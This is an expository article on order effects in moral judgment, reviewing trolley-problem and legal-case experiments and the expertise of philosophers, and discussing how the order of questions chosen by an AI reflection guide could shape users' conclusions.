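# Order effects on moral judgment and the sequencing of questions in AI-guided reflection

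## What an order effect is and why it matters for AI-guided reflection

An order effect on moral judgment is a difference in judgment caused only by the order in which people meet cases, questions or arguments. Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same two dilemmas. Ana first reads that a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and that a bystander could turn it onto a side track, where it would kill one. She judges how good or bad it would be to turn the trolley. Then she reads and judges a second case, in which the only way to save the five is to push somebody into the trolley's path. Ben reads and judges the same texts in the opposite order. If Ben judges turning the trolley more harshly than Ana does, and only the order explains the difference, that is an order effect.

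Psychologists and philosophers have mostly studied order effects to find out how far anyone should trust intuitions about moral cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that professional philosophers show these effects too. The effects now also matter in practice. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of how people describe their use of chatbots, reports that users bring them moral dilemmas and questions about faith and the purpose of their lives. Some of these users doubted that AI should play any role in shaping moral or religious beliefs. But a chatbot can influence a belief without arguing for it. A system that helps someone think through a moral question has to raise one case before another, and if verdicts depend on order, the sequence it chooses can change what the person concludes.

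### The trolley cases and the doctrine of double effect

The philosopher Philippa Foot invented the original case in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track onto another, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both must choose between one life and five, yet Foot expected readers to accept the driver steering towards the one man and to be appalled at the judge framing the innocent man.

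Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, moved the decision from the driver to a bystander next to a switch. The driver has to choose between killing five people and killing one, which makes his case easy to answer, but a bystander who does nothing only fails to save the five. Thomson thought it was still permissible for the bystander to throw the switch. She contrasted this with a case in which the bystander stands on a footbridge and can stop the trolley only by shoving a very large man over the railing. Everyone she asked said that this would be wrong.

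Experiments use standardised versions of these stories. Schwitzgebel and Cushman used three in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with a runaway boxcar in place of the trolley. In Switch, flipping a switch diverts the boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In Push, a hiker with a heavy backpack stands on a footbridge, and the only way to save the five is to push him into the path of the boxcar, which kills him and stops. (The usual telling adds that the person deciding whether to push is too light to stop the vehicle by jumping.) Drop is the same as Push, except that nobody touches the hiker and he falls through a trapdoor opened by a lever.

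The number of deaths is the same in all three cases, so anyone who judges them differently needs some other reason. The best-known is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Foot explained that people directly intend their ends and the means they choose, and only "obliquely" intend the consequences they foresee but neither want nor need. The doctrine sometimes permits people to bring about obliquely what it would be wrong to intend directly. Foot pointed out that if the man on the track found a foothold and survived, the tram driver would not climb down and kill him with a crowbar. The judge, however, needs his victim dead, and would have to find another way if the hanging failed.

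To test whether an agent uses someone, Thomson considered asking whether the five could still have been saved if the one person had vanished just before the agent acted. They could in Switch, because the boxcar could still be diverted onto the empty sidetrack, but not in Push or Drop, because only the hiker can stop the boxcar. So the doctrine distinguishes Switch from Push and Drop, but not Push from Drop, which differ in physical contact. The point of including Drop in an experiment is that if people judge Push more harshly than Drop, the doctrine can't be the reason.

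The doctrine permits causing a harm that one foresees but does not intend only under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives traditional formulations with four: the act must be good or at least morally neutral in itself, the agent must not intend the bad effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be weighty enough to justify allowing the harm. Plausible versions also require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives.

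Philosophers also disagree about whether the doctrine explains the trolley cases. Foot herself came to prefer a different account, in which the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. On this account, the driver must injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, while the judge would be injuring one man to help others. Thomson doubted the doctrine because of a variant in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the body of the one man on it keeps the trolley from reaching them. By the vanishing test, the bystander now uses that man, but Thomson could not believe that a bit of extra track makes a major moral difference. She proposed instead that a bystander may redirect an existing threat from five people to one, as long as the means do not themselves infringe anyone's rights, as shoving a man does. According to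 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she changed her mind decades later and argued that the bystander should not throw the switch.

People disagree so much about moral questions that there is no agreed list of correct verdicts to check their answers against. Order effects are useful partly because researchers can detect them without knowing which verdict is right. They only have to keep the text the same, change the order, and see whether the verdict changes.

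### Order within a case and order between cases

In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) distinguish two levels at which order can apply. A within-scenario order effect comes from the order of the facts about a single case. For example, one group might read about the harm an action does before the good, while another group reads about the good first. If the groups judge the action differently, the order has affected how people weigh the facts.

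A between-scenarios order effect occurs when judging one case influences the verdict on a later one, as when someone's judgment of Push affects their verdict on Switch. This influence is called carry-over. To detect it, Wiegmann and colleagues compare the verdict people give on a case straight after a different one with a baseline, the verdict people give when no other case comes immediately before it. Most research on trolley cases concerns carry-over. A system that leads someone through a moral question can produce both kinds of order effect, because it decides how to describe each case and which case comes next.

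### The standard experiment

Researchers usually measure carry-over with an AB/BA design. They pick two cases, such as Switch (A) and Push (B), and a computer randomly assigns each participant to read them in the order AB or BA, a method called counterbalancing. Participants rate each case after reading it. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's version, everyone judged Switch and either Push or Drop on a scale from 1 ("extremely morally good") through 4 ("neither good nor bad") to 7 ("extremely morally bad").

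The comparison that matters is between two groups' ratings of the same case:

order effect on Switch = average rating of Switch after Push − average rating of Switch in first place

A positive number means that people judge flipping the switch more harshly when they have just judged Push. Comparing one group's ratings of Switch and Push would not isolate the effect of order, because the cases differ in content as well as position. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, such as age, temperament and moral outlook, so a difference too large to put down to chance must come from the order. The same subtraction for Push gives a separate number, which may differ in size because order may change judgments of one case but not the other.

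Researchers can also count equivalent ratings, where a person gives both cases the same score. This measure is in some ways more informative, because under the doctrine of double effect the two cases differ morally. If the share of equivalent ratings depends on the order, then order influences whether people see a moral difference, not just how severely they judge the cases.

In the basic design, participants who judge Switch second could be influenced by Push itself or by having already judged any case, since by then they may be bored or have settled into a way of using the scale. Adding a group that judges an unrelated case before Switch would help to separate the two explanations.

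The more serious limit is that group totals don't show how many individuals the order affects. Suppose, with invented numbers and a simple yes-or-no question, that 80 people in 100 approve of flipping the switch when Switch comes first, and 60 in 100 approve when it comes after Push. Putting Push first might have turned 20 people in every 100 from yes to no and left everyone else alone, or it might have turned 40 from yes to no and another 20 from no to yes, changing 60 answers in all. Each participant answers in one order only, so the data can't show which happened. Even if half of each group approved, and the totals therefore showed no difference, order might have changed nobody's answer or, in principle, everybody's.

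Statisticians know this problem from medical trials. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that even a randomized trial cannot determine exactly the probability that a treatment benefits an individual without strong, untestable assumptions. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) likewise treats that probability as one researchers can only bound. In the invented example, the share of people affected by order lies between 20% and 60%.

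Asking the same people again in the reverse order doesn't solve this problem, because by then they have already seen both cases. Wiegmann and colleagues do try to look beyond group averages. They count a verdict as transferred when someone's rating of the later case differs from the average rating by a separate group who saw that case alone, and differs in the direction of that person's rating of the earlier case. This is a sensible way to find out what sort of answers lie behind a shift in the average, but it is weaker evidence about any one person, since someone who judges Switch harshly after Push may have judged it harshly anyway. Likewise, if Ben judges the switch more harshly than Ana does, the order may be the reason, or he may just be stricter.

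### What a reflection guide does

A reflection guide is an AI system that chooses which cases, questions or arguments a person considers next. It has a more modest job than the "Artificial Moral Assistant" that *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) adopts from recent philosophy. Users give this assistant their own moral principles, and it recommends how best to follow them in a particular situation. A reflection guide doesn't have to recommend anything or express any moral view.

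Imagine Ana asks a guide whether it can ever be right to sacrifice one person for several. The guide describes Switch and asks what she would do. "I'd flip it," Ana says. "Five lives matter more than one." The guide describes Push and asks whether the same reason applies. Ana hesitates, then says it must, although she doesn't like it. Suppose the guide starts with Push instead. "No," Ana says, "you can't kill someone to save other people." The guide describes Switch and asks whether the same reason applies, and this time she hesitates over whether to let the five die.

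The guide asks the same fair questions in both versions, but their order changes which principle Ana commits to first and which case she then has to reconcile with it. The dialogue is made up, so it isn't evidence of what real people do, but it shows how a guide could influence a conclusion without giving any arguments.

Working systems of this kind exist. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, a study from Google DeepMind and MIT, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had people talk to one for seven minutes before they discussed a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in a group. The system's instructions forbid it to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the user's stance, or try to make the user less extreme. Before each reply, it has to check what the user has already made clear and what remains "important but under explored",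 and it should take up one aspect at a time. It may raise a competing consideration itself, but not one objection after another over several turns, because that could put the user on the defensive. From the sixth minute on, it moves towards a summary.

The neutrality rules govern what the system says about the policy but leave many other choices to the system. At every turn the model has to identify what is under-explored, and whatever it ranks as less urgent comes later or, with only seven minutes, not at all. Li and colleagues themselves warn that even a carefully engineered "neutral" AI could subtly and unintentionally steer public opinion.

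No change to the instructions would remove the sequence. A guide could show all the cases on one screen, but people would still read one first. It could let users pick the next topic, which would give them part of the choice, but the guide would still have to write the menu and list something first. If it shuffled the cases, each user would still see them in a particular order.

A guide steers a person when its choices change the person's conclusion, whether or not it intends to. It has to ask its questions in some order, but that order steers the person only if a different order would have led them to a different conclusion. Can a guide avoid steering, then, and does it help to choose the order at random?

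## Experiments with the general public: how one case changes the verdict on the next

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) ran some of the earliest experiments on the order of moral dilemmas, reported in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*. They gave people a short series of dilemmas, in one order or its reverse, and asked them to rate how strongly they agreed with the action in each, from −5 to +5. One series contained only trolley cases: Switch, Push, and a case in which pressing a button makes the trolley jump onto a bridge, where it kills someone. The other two mixed different kinds of dilemma. One combined Switch with two medical cases, where the only way to save five dying people is to give a healthy person a fatal brain scan in one case, or to cut him up for his organs in the other.

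Petrinovich and O'Neill concluded that order mattered in the trolley series but had no major effect in the other two. Wiegmann and colleagues later reanalysed the data by comparing the ratings of each case in the two orders, and found that ratings of at least one case shifted in each series. In the medical series, average agreement with flipping the switch was 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it came last. In the trolley series, Switch and the button case shifted but Push didn't. The conclusions differ partly because Petrinovich and O'Neill tested whether the whole pattern of answers depended on order, which can miss a change in one case. But comparing cases one by one makes a chance difference more likely, so the reanalysis provides only tentative evidence of a pattern.

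Others had seen the same pattern. In a 2008 experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, which Wiegmann and colleagues review, 94% of participants found it acceptable to flip the switch when Switch came first, but only 78% did after judging Push. Acceptance of pushing hardly differed, at 46% when Push came first and 48% when it came second. The philosopher Alastair Norcross noticed that most of his students approve of diverting the trolley if they consider it first, but far fewer do after a case about killing someone for his organs.

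### Five cases from Push to Switch

From these results Wiegmann and colleagues drew a hypothesis. People judge a usually acceptable action more harshly when they have just condemned another one, but they don't judge a usually unacceptable action more leniently when they have just approved of one. They also expected carry-over to be stronger between similar cases, so they designed a sequence in which each case differs only a little from its neighbours. In all five, a runaway train threatens three railway workers, and an employee called Karl can save them only by causing one other person's death:

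1. Push: Karl pushes a large person off a bridge into the train's path.
2. Drop: Karl presses a button that opens a trapdoor under the person on the bridge.
3. Karl redirects a second train, with a person inside, into the path of the first.
4. Karl redirects an empty second train into the path of the first, and it runs over a person on the connecting track.
5. Switch: Karl diverts the runaway train onto a parallel track, where it runs over one person.

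To get a baseline, the researchers had 100 students judge one case each. The students rated whether Karl should act, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"). Another 50 people judged all five cases, with 25 people seeing them in the order above and 25 in reverse. They saw one case at a time on a computer and couldn't change earlier answers.

| Case | Judged alone | Sequence starting with Push | Sequence starting with Switch |
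|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Drop | 3.40 | 2.12 | 3.24 |
| Second train with a person inside | 4.15 | 2.52 | 3.84 |
| Empty second train | 4.40 | 2.52 | 3.84 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 2.68 | 4.08 |

When the sequence started with Switch, the ratings stayed close to those from people who saw a single case. When it started with Push, every later case got a lower rating, and Switch was rated 1.4 points lower. Because the scale has no midpoint, each rating leans towards yes or no. About seven in ten participants thought Karl should divert the train when Switch came first, and about seven in ten thought he shouldn't when it came last. Push had exactly the same average rating in both positions.

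The asymmetry arises because people who disagreed with the action in the first case changed their answer much less often than people who agreed with it. Of the 20 people who started with Push and disagreed with pushing, only three then agreed with diverting the train in Switch. Of the 17 who started with Switch and agreed with diverting the train, 11 then disagreed with pushing in Push.

Fifty people is a small sample, but the shift was clearly larger than chance would explain. Why it was so much larger than in earlier studies is less clear. Wiegmann and colleagues think the small steps between cases made it hard for people to see any of them as fundamentally different from Push. But people who had answered no four times in a row may simply have kept answering no. The experiment didn't vary how similar the cases were, and it tested only the two orders in which they get steadily more or less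 acceptable.

### Emotion left over from the first case

Emotion may explain why Push affects Switch but not the other way round. Joshua Greene and his collaborators found in brain-imaging studies that cases like Push activate regions associated with emotion more than cases like Switch do. On this account, reading about pushing someone to his death produces an aversion that hasn't faded by the time people read the next case, so flipping the switch feels worse too. Switch arouses little emotion that could carry over to Push, and Push would produce its own aversion anyway. If this is right, reading any sufficiently upsetting story first should make people judge Switch more harshly.

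Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, ran five experiments to find which features of Push affect judgments of Switch. In the first, some participants judged Switch alone. Others judged it after Push, after a story about a brother and sister who sleep together, or after a newspaper report about a couple who neglected their baby while raising a virtual girl in an online game. Average agreement with diverting the train was 4.02 out of 6 for Switch alone and 3.28 after Push. The other two upsetting stories made no detectable difference.

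Another of Wiegmann and Okan's experiments makes it unlikely that incest and neglect simply arouse the wrong kind of emotion and that horror at a killing would carry over. They wrote a version of Push in which killing the man saves nobody. This is presumably no less upsetting than the original, yet Switch averaged 4.26 after it and 4.40 alone, a difference well within chance. The usual Push, with three people to save, lowered Switch again. A version with a hundred people to save also lowered it, but by less, probably because participants were fairly tolerant of pushing one man to save a hundred and so had fewer refusals to carry over. For Push to affect Switch, then, it has to involve trading one life for others, not just a horrible act.

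In the last of the five experiments, a case with no train, about killing a healthy person to give his organs to three patients, also lowered ratings of Switch, although less than Push did. It made no difference whether participants judged the first case or only read it. So a reflection guide might influence someone's verdict with a case it describes but never asks about.

Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, paired Switch with Drop, a less emotional case than Push. Participants distinguished more sharply between Drop and Switch when Switch came first, which the researchers take as evidence that order matters even without a strong emotion. But Switch itself was rated only 0.3 points lower after Drop, which could easily be chance, and the emotion account also predicts a weaker effect from a less upsetting case. The researchers attribute the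 weaker effect to people judging Drop and Switch more alike to begin with, which leaves less room for change.

### A wish to be consistent

Schwitzgebel and Cushman proposed an account that combines emotion with a wish to be consistent. People feel they should treat two actions with the same outcome alike, and when their intuitions about the two conflict, they follow the stronger one. Most people feel strongly that pushing is wrong and less strongly that flipping the switch is right. Someone who has condemned pushing can therefore go on to condemn flipping the switch, while someone who has approved of the switch still can't accept pushing. On this account, the order of the cases should change the verdict that people hold less firmly.

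To test whether middling verdicts are the ones that change, Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, raised the number of people in danger from three to 1,000. Participants became more favourable to both actions, so the rating for Push moved closer to the middle of the six-point scale (3.08) and the rating for Switch moved closer to the top (4.94). Push should then have been affected by order, and Switch should not. Instead, Switch fell to 3.66 after Push, a slightly bigger drop than with three people, and Push didn't change significantly after Switch.

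This is good evidence that the asymmetry isn't due only to how much room is left on the scale. It is weaker evidence about confidence, because the researchers inferred confidence from the ratings and didn't measure it separately. An average near the middle may come from people who are unsure or from confident people who disagree with each other.

People may also try to be consistent with a principle they used in an earlier case. Wiegmann and colleagues speculated that people feel a need to justify forbidding something, but usually not allowing it. Someone who refuses to push may think "You must not kill an innocent person" and then find that the same rule forbids flipping the switch. Someone who approves of flipping the switch may never formulate a rule.

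Wiegmann and Okan tried in two experiments to make people think of the principle of saving the greater number. In one, they had students justify their verdict on Switch before judging the other cases. In the other, they began with a case where one train threatens one person, a second train threatens three, and there is only time to save either the one or the three. Neither change affected the verdicts that followed. People may not be applying a principle at all. It may also be, as the researchers acknowledge, that "save the greater number" is too weak to overcome the intuition against killing, whereas "do not kill" is strong enough to overcome approval of using the switch.

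### Causal model theory

Wiegmann and Waldmann have a different explanation, which they call a causal model theory. It concerns the part of a case that people pay attention to, and it starts from how the good and bad outcomes come about:

- In Switch, diverting the train has two separate effects. It saves the people on the main track and it kills the person on the side track. Someone can think about either effect without the other.
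- In Push, both effects lie on a single path. The push kills the man, and his body saves the others by stopping the train. Someone can think about the killing without the rescue, but can't trace how the push saves anyone without passing through the killing.

Most people who judge Switch by itself approve of it. According to the theory, this is because they focus on the path from the action to the rescue, whereas in Push they focus on the path to the death. If Push comes first, people carry that focus over to Switch, where they find a matching path from the action to a death, so flipping the switch looks more like killing. If Switch comes first, their focus on the rescue doesn't carry over, because no path in Push leads to the rescue without going through the death. Wiegmann and Waldmann compare Switch to an ambiguous drawing, which people see differently after looking at a clear one.

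The theory therefore predicts carry-over only if the path that people focus on in the first case has a counterpart in the second, and people normally judge the two cases differently. The bigger the normal difference, the bigger the shift can be.

Wiegmann and Waldmann designed PosPush, a positive counterpart of Push, to separate this theory from its rivals. Three people are standing on the track, and their bodies would stop the train before it reached a fourth person further along. Pushing the three off the track saves them, but the train then kills the fourth. The death follows from the rescue, so any path traced to the death must include the rescue. The theory implies that neither case can affect judgments of the other, even though people usually condemn pushing in Push and approve of it in PosPush.

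The results matched this prediction. Push averaged 2.08 when it came first and 2.20 after PosPush, while PosPush averaged 4.27 when it came first and 4.34 after Push. PosPush should have been rated lower after Push if aversion simply carried over, or if people wanted to treat actions with similar outcomes alike. The 4.27 rating for PosPush is about the same as the usual rating for Switch, which Push does lower. This counts against a possible defense of the consistency account, that people feel too strongly about PosPush to change their minds.

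The theory also implies that PosPush should make people more favourable to Switch, but the evidence for this is weak. The average rose from 4.28 to 4.69, which is statistically significant only under a test that assumes the direction of the change in advance.

Another experiment examined the shift of attention itself by having participants rate each action from 1 (a clear case of killing) to 6 (a clear case of saving). Switch averaged 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 when it came after Push, while the ratings of Push and PosPush didn't depend on order. This fits both the theory and an earlier finding by Petrinovich and O'Neill that people resolve dilemmas differently depending on whether the same outcomes are worded as killing or as saving. But the causation could run the other way, since people who have become more critical of flipping the switch, for whatever reason, may be more willing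 to call it killing.

Wiegmann and Waldmann found the same asymmetry without trolleys, in stories about a burning building, a shark and poisonous fumes in a hospital. In one version of the shark story, a bystander can save three people by shooting a man on a pier, who falls into the water and gets eaten. In the other, a loud noise would send the shark towards a different swimmer. Across the three stories, average agreement with actions that have separate good and bad effects fell from 3.87 to 3.33 after a case in which somebody's death was the means of saving others. The reverse order had no significant effect on judgments of the second case. The shift appeared even when the two cases came from different stories, so it can't depend only on the cases looking alike.

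The size of the effect is fairly steady when Switch comes straight after Push. These are the average ratings from experiments that used the six-point scale:

| Experiment | Switch first or alone | Switch after Push | Push first | Push after Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiegmann and Okan, upsetting stories | 4.02 | 3.28 | | |
| Wiegmann and Okan, organ transplant | 4.35 | 3.37 | | |
| Wiegmann and Waldmann, basic pair | 4.40 | 3.51 | 2.40 | 2.45 |
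| Wiegmann and Waldmann, three people in danger | 4.52 | 3.39 | 2.41 | 2.70 |
| Wiegmann and Waldmann, 1,000 people in danger | 4.94 | 3.66 | 3.08 | 3.37 |

Ratings of Switch fall by 0.7 to 1.3 points. Ratings of Push rise a little after Switch in all three experiments that measured this. None of these rises is significant, but experiments of this size could easily miss a real shift of 0.3 points, so Switch may have a weak influence on Push.

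### Sacrificing teacups

The asymmetry did not hold when objects replaced people. Mihailov and colleagues first replicated the standard result with 162 participants, who judged Switch more harshly after Push but judged Push about the same in either position. They then used two teacup cases that Nichols and Mallon had devised for an earlier study. In one, a toy train will smash five cups unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will smash one. In the other, a toy truck will wreck the cups unless somebody stops it by throwing one of them at it. These cases have the same causal structure as Switch and Push, so causal model theory predicts the usual asymmetry. The emotion account predicts no order effect, because very few people are horrified by a broken cup.

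The results were a problem for both. In one experiment, 333 participants rated whether the action broke a household rule against breaking cups. They thought throwing a cup broke the rule more clearly than diverting the train did, but the order of the cases made no difference. In another, 311 participants rated whether the person should act, and here order did matter. They found diverting the toy train less acceptable after the throwing case, by 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread), and throwing a cup more acceptable after the train case, by 0.27.

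Asking about rules doesn't by itself remove order effects. When Mihailov and colleagues went back to human victims, people who had just judged Push were more inclined to think that flipping the switch broke a rule against killing, though the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The researchers suggest that causal paths matter less when the things at stake have no moral status, because objects such as cups lack a person's right not to be used for the benefit of others.

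That might explain why order made no difference to judgments about the household rule, but it doesn't explain why order affected both cases when people judged what the person should do. The researchers call this a puzzle and want to see the result replicated. A wish to be consistent would explain it fairly well. Few people feel strongly about throwing a cup, so they can change either verdict to match the other. Different pairs of cases may involve different mechanisms, and the evidence against the consistency account comes mostly from dilemmas about killing.

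### Case order in legal decisions

Under all of these explanations, if the second verdict moves, it moves towards the first. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports a pair of cases for which the second verdict moved away from the first. In its five studies, 1,023 people without legal expertise took the role of a judge or juror.

In the first study, 199 people acted as the judge in a civil case, deciding whether a patient could end his life in the hospital so that his organs could save two other people. He had multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other. Participants rated the acceptability of the multiple sclerosis application at 57.9 out of 100 on average when it came first and 43.4 when it followed the depression case, a shift of 0.43 standard deviations. Of the 98 people who judged the multiple sclerosis application first, 61 granted it,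 compared with 39 of the 101 who judged it second. The depression application averaged 32.8 when it came first and 27.2 when it came second, a difference that could be due to chance.

So far this resembles Push and Switch, but the depression case wasn't completely stable. The number who granted it fell significantly, from 21 of 101 to 9 of 98, when it followed the more acceptable case. This moved judgments of it further away from those of the preceding case.

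The second study showed a much clearer shift of this kind. It used two stories, based on an English trial of 1884, about three starving sailors adrift in a lifeboat. In the apprentice case, the captain and the mate secretly decide to kill the apprentice, and they eat him. In the captain case, all three agree to draw lots, and the captain loses and lets the others kill him. Participants acted as jurors and decided whether the survivors were guilty of murder or had a defence of duress of circumstances, which covers people who break the law to save a life. They also rated how reasonable it was to argue this defence.

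The apprentice case had an average rating of 51.5 out of 100 when it came first and 36.2 when it came after the captain case, a shift of 0.51 standard deviations. Ratings of the captain case, which people judged more leniently, didn't change significantly. A third study, with 300 participants, replicated the result: 72 of 102 people convicted the apprentice's killers when they judged that case alone, and 90 of 98 did after the captain case.

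If people wanted to be consistent, they should have been more lenient about the apprentice case after judging another case leniently. Causal model theory doesn't predict the result either. In both stories the survivors live because they kill and eat somebody, so the causal path is the same, and any influence of one case on the other should have made the two verdicts more similar.

Telling people about a fairer way to choose the victim did not clearly make them more likely to convict. The researchers tested this because the obvious explanation for the order effect is that the captain case shows people such a method, which makes the secret killing look worse. In the third study, some participants read a speech by a prosecutor who argued that the sailors should have drawn lots. They convicted in 75 of 100 cases, hardly more than people who judged the apprentice case alone. The fifth study used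 a more vivid example, the true story of survivors from the whaling ship *Essex*, who drew lots after a whale sank their ship in 1820. When later asked what the accused could have done differently, 37% of these participants mentioned a fairer method, compared with 9% of those who read a neutral speech. But the conviction rates were 68% and 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the fourth study, letting students discuss the case in small groups made no difference to convictions.

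These tests don't rule out the explanation, since most people who read about the *Essex* didn't mention a lottery when asked. Having to judge a fair killing may also make its fairness more vivid than a lawyer's remark does. Still, the result suggests that the information in a case doesn't fully account for its influence on people. Participants also didn't necessarily notice the influence, since 61% of those in the second study thought the first case hadn't affected their answer to the second.

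The legal cases are more realistic than trolley problems, and one pair closely resembles a real trial, but the experiments still differ from court proceedings. A senior judge would decide the hospital case, jurors would deliberate for much longer, and courts have precedents to follow. The studies add the finding that the direction of an order effect depends on the pair of cases. Someone who wants to make a user more lenient can't rely on first showing a case that people judge leniently, because the next one may look worse by comparison.

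### Judging cases side by side

Showing people cases together instead of one after another may not solve the problem, because it can also change their verdicts. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues, 2017) compared these joint evaluations with separate ones for Switch and Drop. Most people who judge the cases separately favour acting in Switch and object to it in Drop, in line with the doctrine of double effect. When participants considered them together, they tended to give both cases the same answer. Some favoured acting in both because it saves more lives, and others rejected acting in both because it harms someone.

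Showing cases side by side may therefore make each person more consistent while increasing disagreement between people. It also moves their judgments away from the doctrine of double effect. Anyone who thinks the doctrine is correct will see this as a distortion, however consistent the answers are. Barak-Corren and colleagues also found that people who have to choose between two harmful actions prefer the one that saves more lives, even if they find it more aversive.

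Showing two cases side by side can even reverse how people rank them. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 719 participants in total, comparing directly killing one person to save many others with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People judged the direct killing worse when they rated the actions separately, but the indirect killing worse when they rated them together. The reversal appeared both between groups and within the same people. A likely reason is that people find it hard to weigh the number of lives on its own, but notice it when they see another number next to it.

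The form of the question also mattered. In a matching task, people fill in a value that would make two options equally good. Landy and colleagues found that people favored the direct killing more often in this task than when they chose between the actions or rated them. They conclude that people sometimes construct moral judgments on the spot, in response to the task. If so, a side-by-side display produces another verdict rather than revealing one that the sequence had hidden, and somebody has to decide which verdict to trust.

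The same thing happens with more ordinary questions that don't involve killing, such as the treatment choices doctors and patients face. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, gave people pairs of treatments, one more effective and the other offering a better quality of life. Participants gave more priority to effectiveness when they evaluated the treatments together than when they evaluated them one after the other.

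Another possible remedy is to let people answer again. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) compares three ways of having people rejudge pairs of morally equivalent cases: separately, side by side, and side by side after a prompt to check their own consistency. It reports that repeated evaluation reduces inconsistency. This is encouraging for a reflection guide, which can return to an earlier case much more easily than a survey can. But people can also become consistent by changing a good verdict to match a bad one, so less inconsistency doesn't guarantee better answers.

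### How far the effects reach

The influence of Push on Switch is well established. Several groups have found it in experiments over more than a decade, and it appeared again in replications with larger samples. The evidence on why it occurs comes from a narrower group of researchers. Alex Wiegmann is an author of most of the experiments that test competing explanations, including the teacup study, which challenged his own theory.

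It's less certain how much of this applies to the moral questions people bring to a chatbot. Trolley cases state exactly what will happen and leave only two options, but someone deciding whether to move an elderly parent into a care home doesn't know the consequences or all the alternatives. Wiegmann and Waldmann expect similar but perhaps smaller effects when the harm is an injury or a loss of money. They think judgments about lying, cheating or disobeying authority would also depend on kinds of knowledge other than causal structure. They leave open what happens when time passes between the cases, or when people see many more of them. In the order experiments described here, participants usually gave the second verdict minutes after reading the first case, so the results don't show whether the first case's influence would last until the next day.

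It is even harder to assess how order affects firmly held views. Verdicts on Push were stable, which suggests that some verdicts stay much the same after almost any earlier case. But people strongly favoured diverting a train to save 1,000 lives, and seeing Push first still lowered their ratings by more than a point. Most participants also hadn't thought about runaway trains before they took part, so even a strong reaction to Switch is different from a view that someone has defended for years.

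Campaigners act as if well-chosen cases could shift such views. Wiegmann and Waldmann open their article with an advertisement against film piracy that shows people stealing a car and a television before it gets to illegal downloads. They also mention that both sides in the abortion debate use cases that provoke a clear reaction. These examples illustrate a strategy, but the experiments didn't measure whether it works on people who have already made up their minds.

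## Experiments with professional philosophers

Professional philosophers should be less prone to order effects than other people, if anyone is. Many have taught the trolley cases for years, and much of their training is in working out which details of a case matter and why. If the order of the cases affects their verdicts as much as everyone else's, an AI that guides reflection can't count on its users to correct for order by thinking carefully.

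### The expertise defence

Philosophers often test a moral theory against their intuitions about cases, which looks like a bad method if those intuitions depend on which case they read first. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, describe the most popular reply, the expertise defence. It holds that the early experiments tested people with no philosophical training, so they don't show that trained philosophers have the same weakness.

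Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise* names several philosophers who have argued along these lines, including Kirk Ludwig, Antti Kauppinen, Thomas Grundmann, Joachim Horvath and Timothy Williamson. Ludwig compares philosophy to mathematics, where ordinary people's poor intuitions about infinity don't lead anyone to distrust mathematicians. Others say that philosophical training teaches people to notice ambiguity and to tell which details are relevant. Horvath and Williamson also think it's up to critics to prove that philosophers are unreliable.

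Jonathan Weinberg and his co-authors doubt that philosophers get the kind of feedback that produces expertise. A chess player who misjudges a position usually loses the game, but nothing comparable happens to a philosopher who misjudges a trolley case. Philosophers mostly agree with the defence, at least in general terms. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries, reports that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps people acquire it.

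Rini points out that the defence could mean either that philosophers have better intuitions than other people or that they have the same intuitions and use them better, for instance by ignoring the shaky ones when they build a theory. Cushman and Greene (2011) describe the second possibility as expertise in reflection and connect it with reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's verdicts and principles fit together after mutual adjustment. An experiment can test whether philosophers use their intuitions well only if it examines what they conclude from their verdicts as well as the verdicts themselves.

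### The first study

In their 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared professional philosophers with academics from other fields and with people outside academia. They recruited the philosophers mostly by asking heads of department to forward an email to their staff and graduate students. According to Cushman and Greene's early account of the study, about 280 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy took part.

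Participants judged pairs of cases of three types:

- Double effect cases, such as Push and Switch.
- Action and omission cases, where the question is whether causing harm is worse than letting it happen. In one pair, somebody either snatches a life vest from a drowning person or fails to offer him one.
- Moral luck cases, where two people behave in the same way but only one of them does serious harm. One drunk driver hits a tree, for example, and another hits a girl.

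Order affected all three groups. Schwitzgebel (2011) reports how many people gave Push and Switch equivalent ratings:

| Group | Switch first | Push first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

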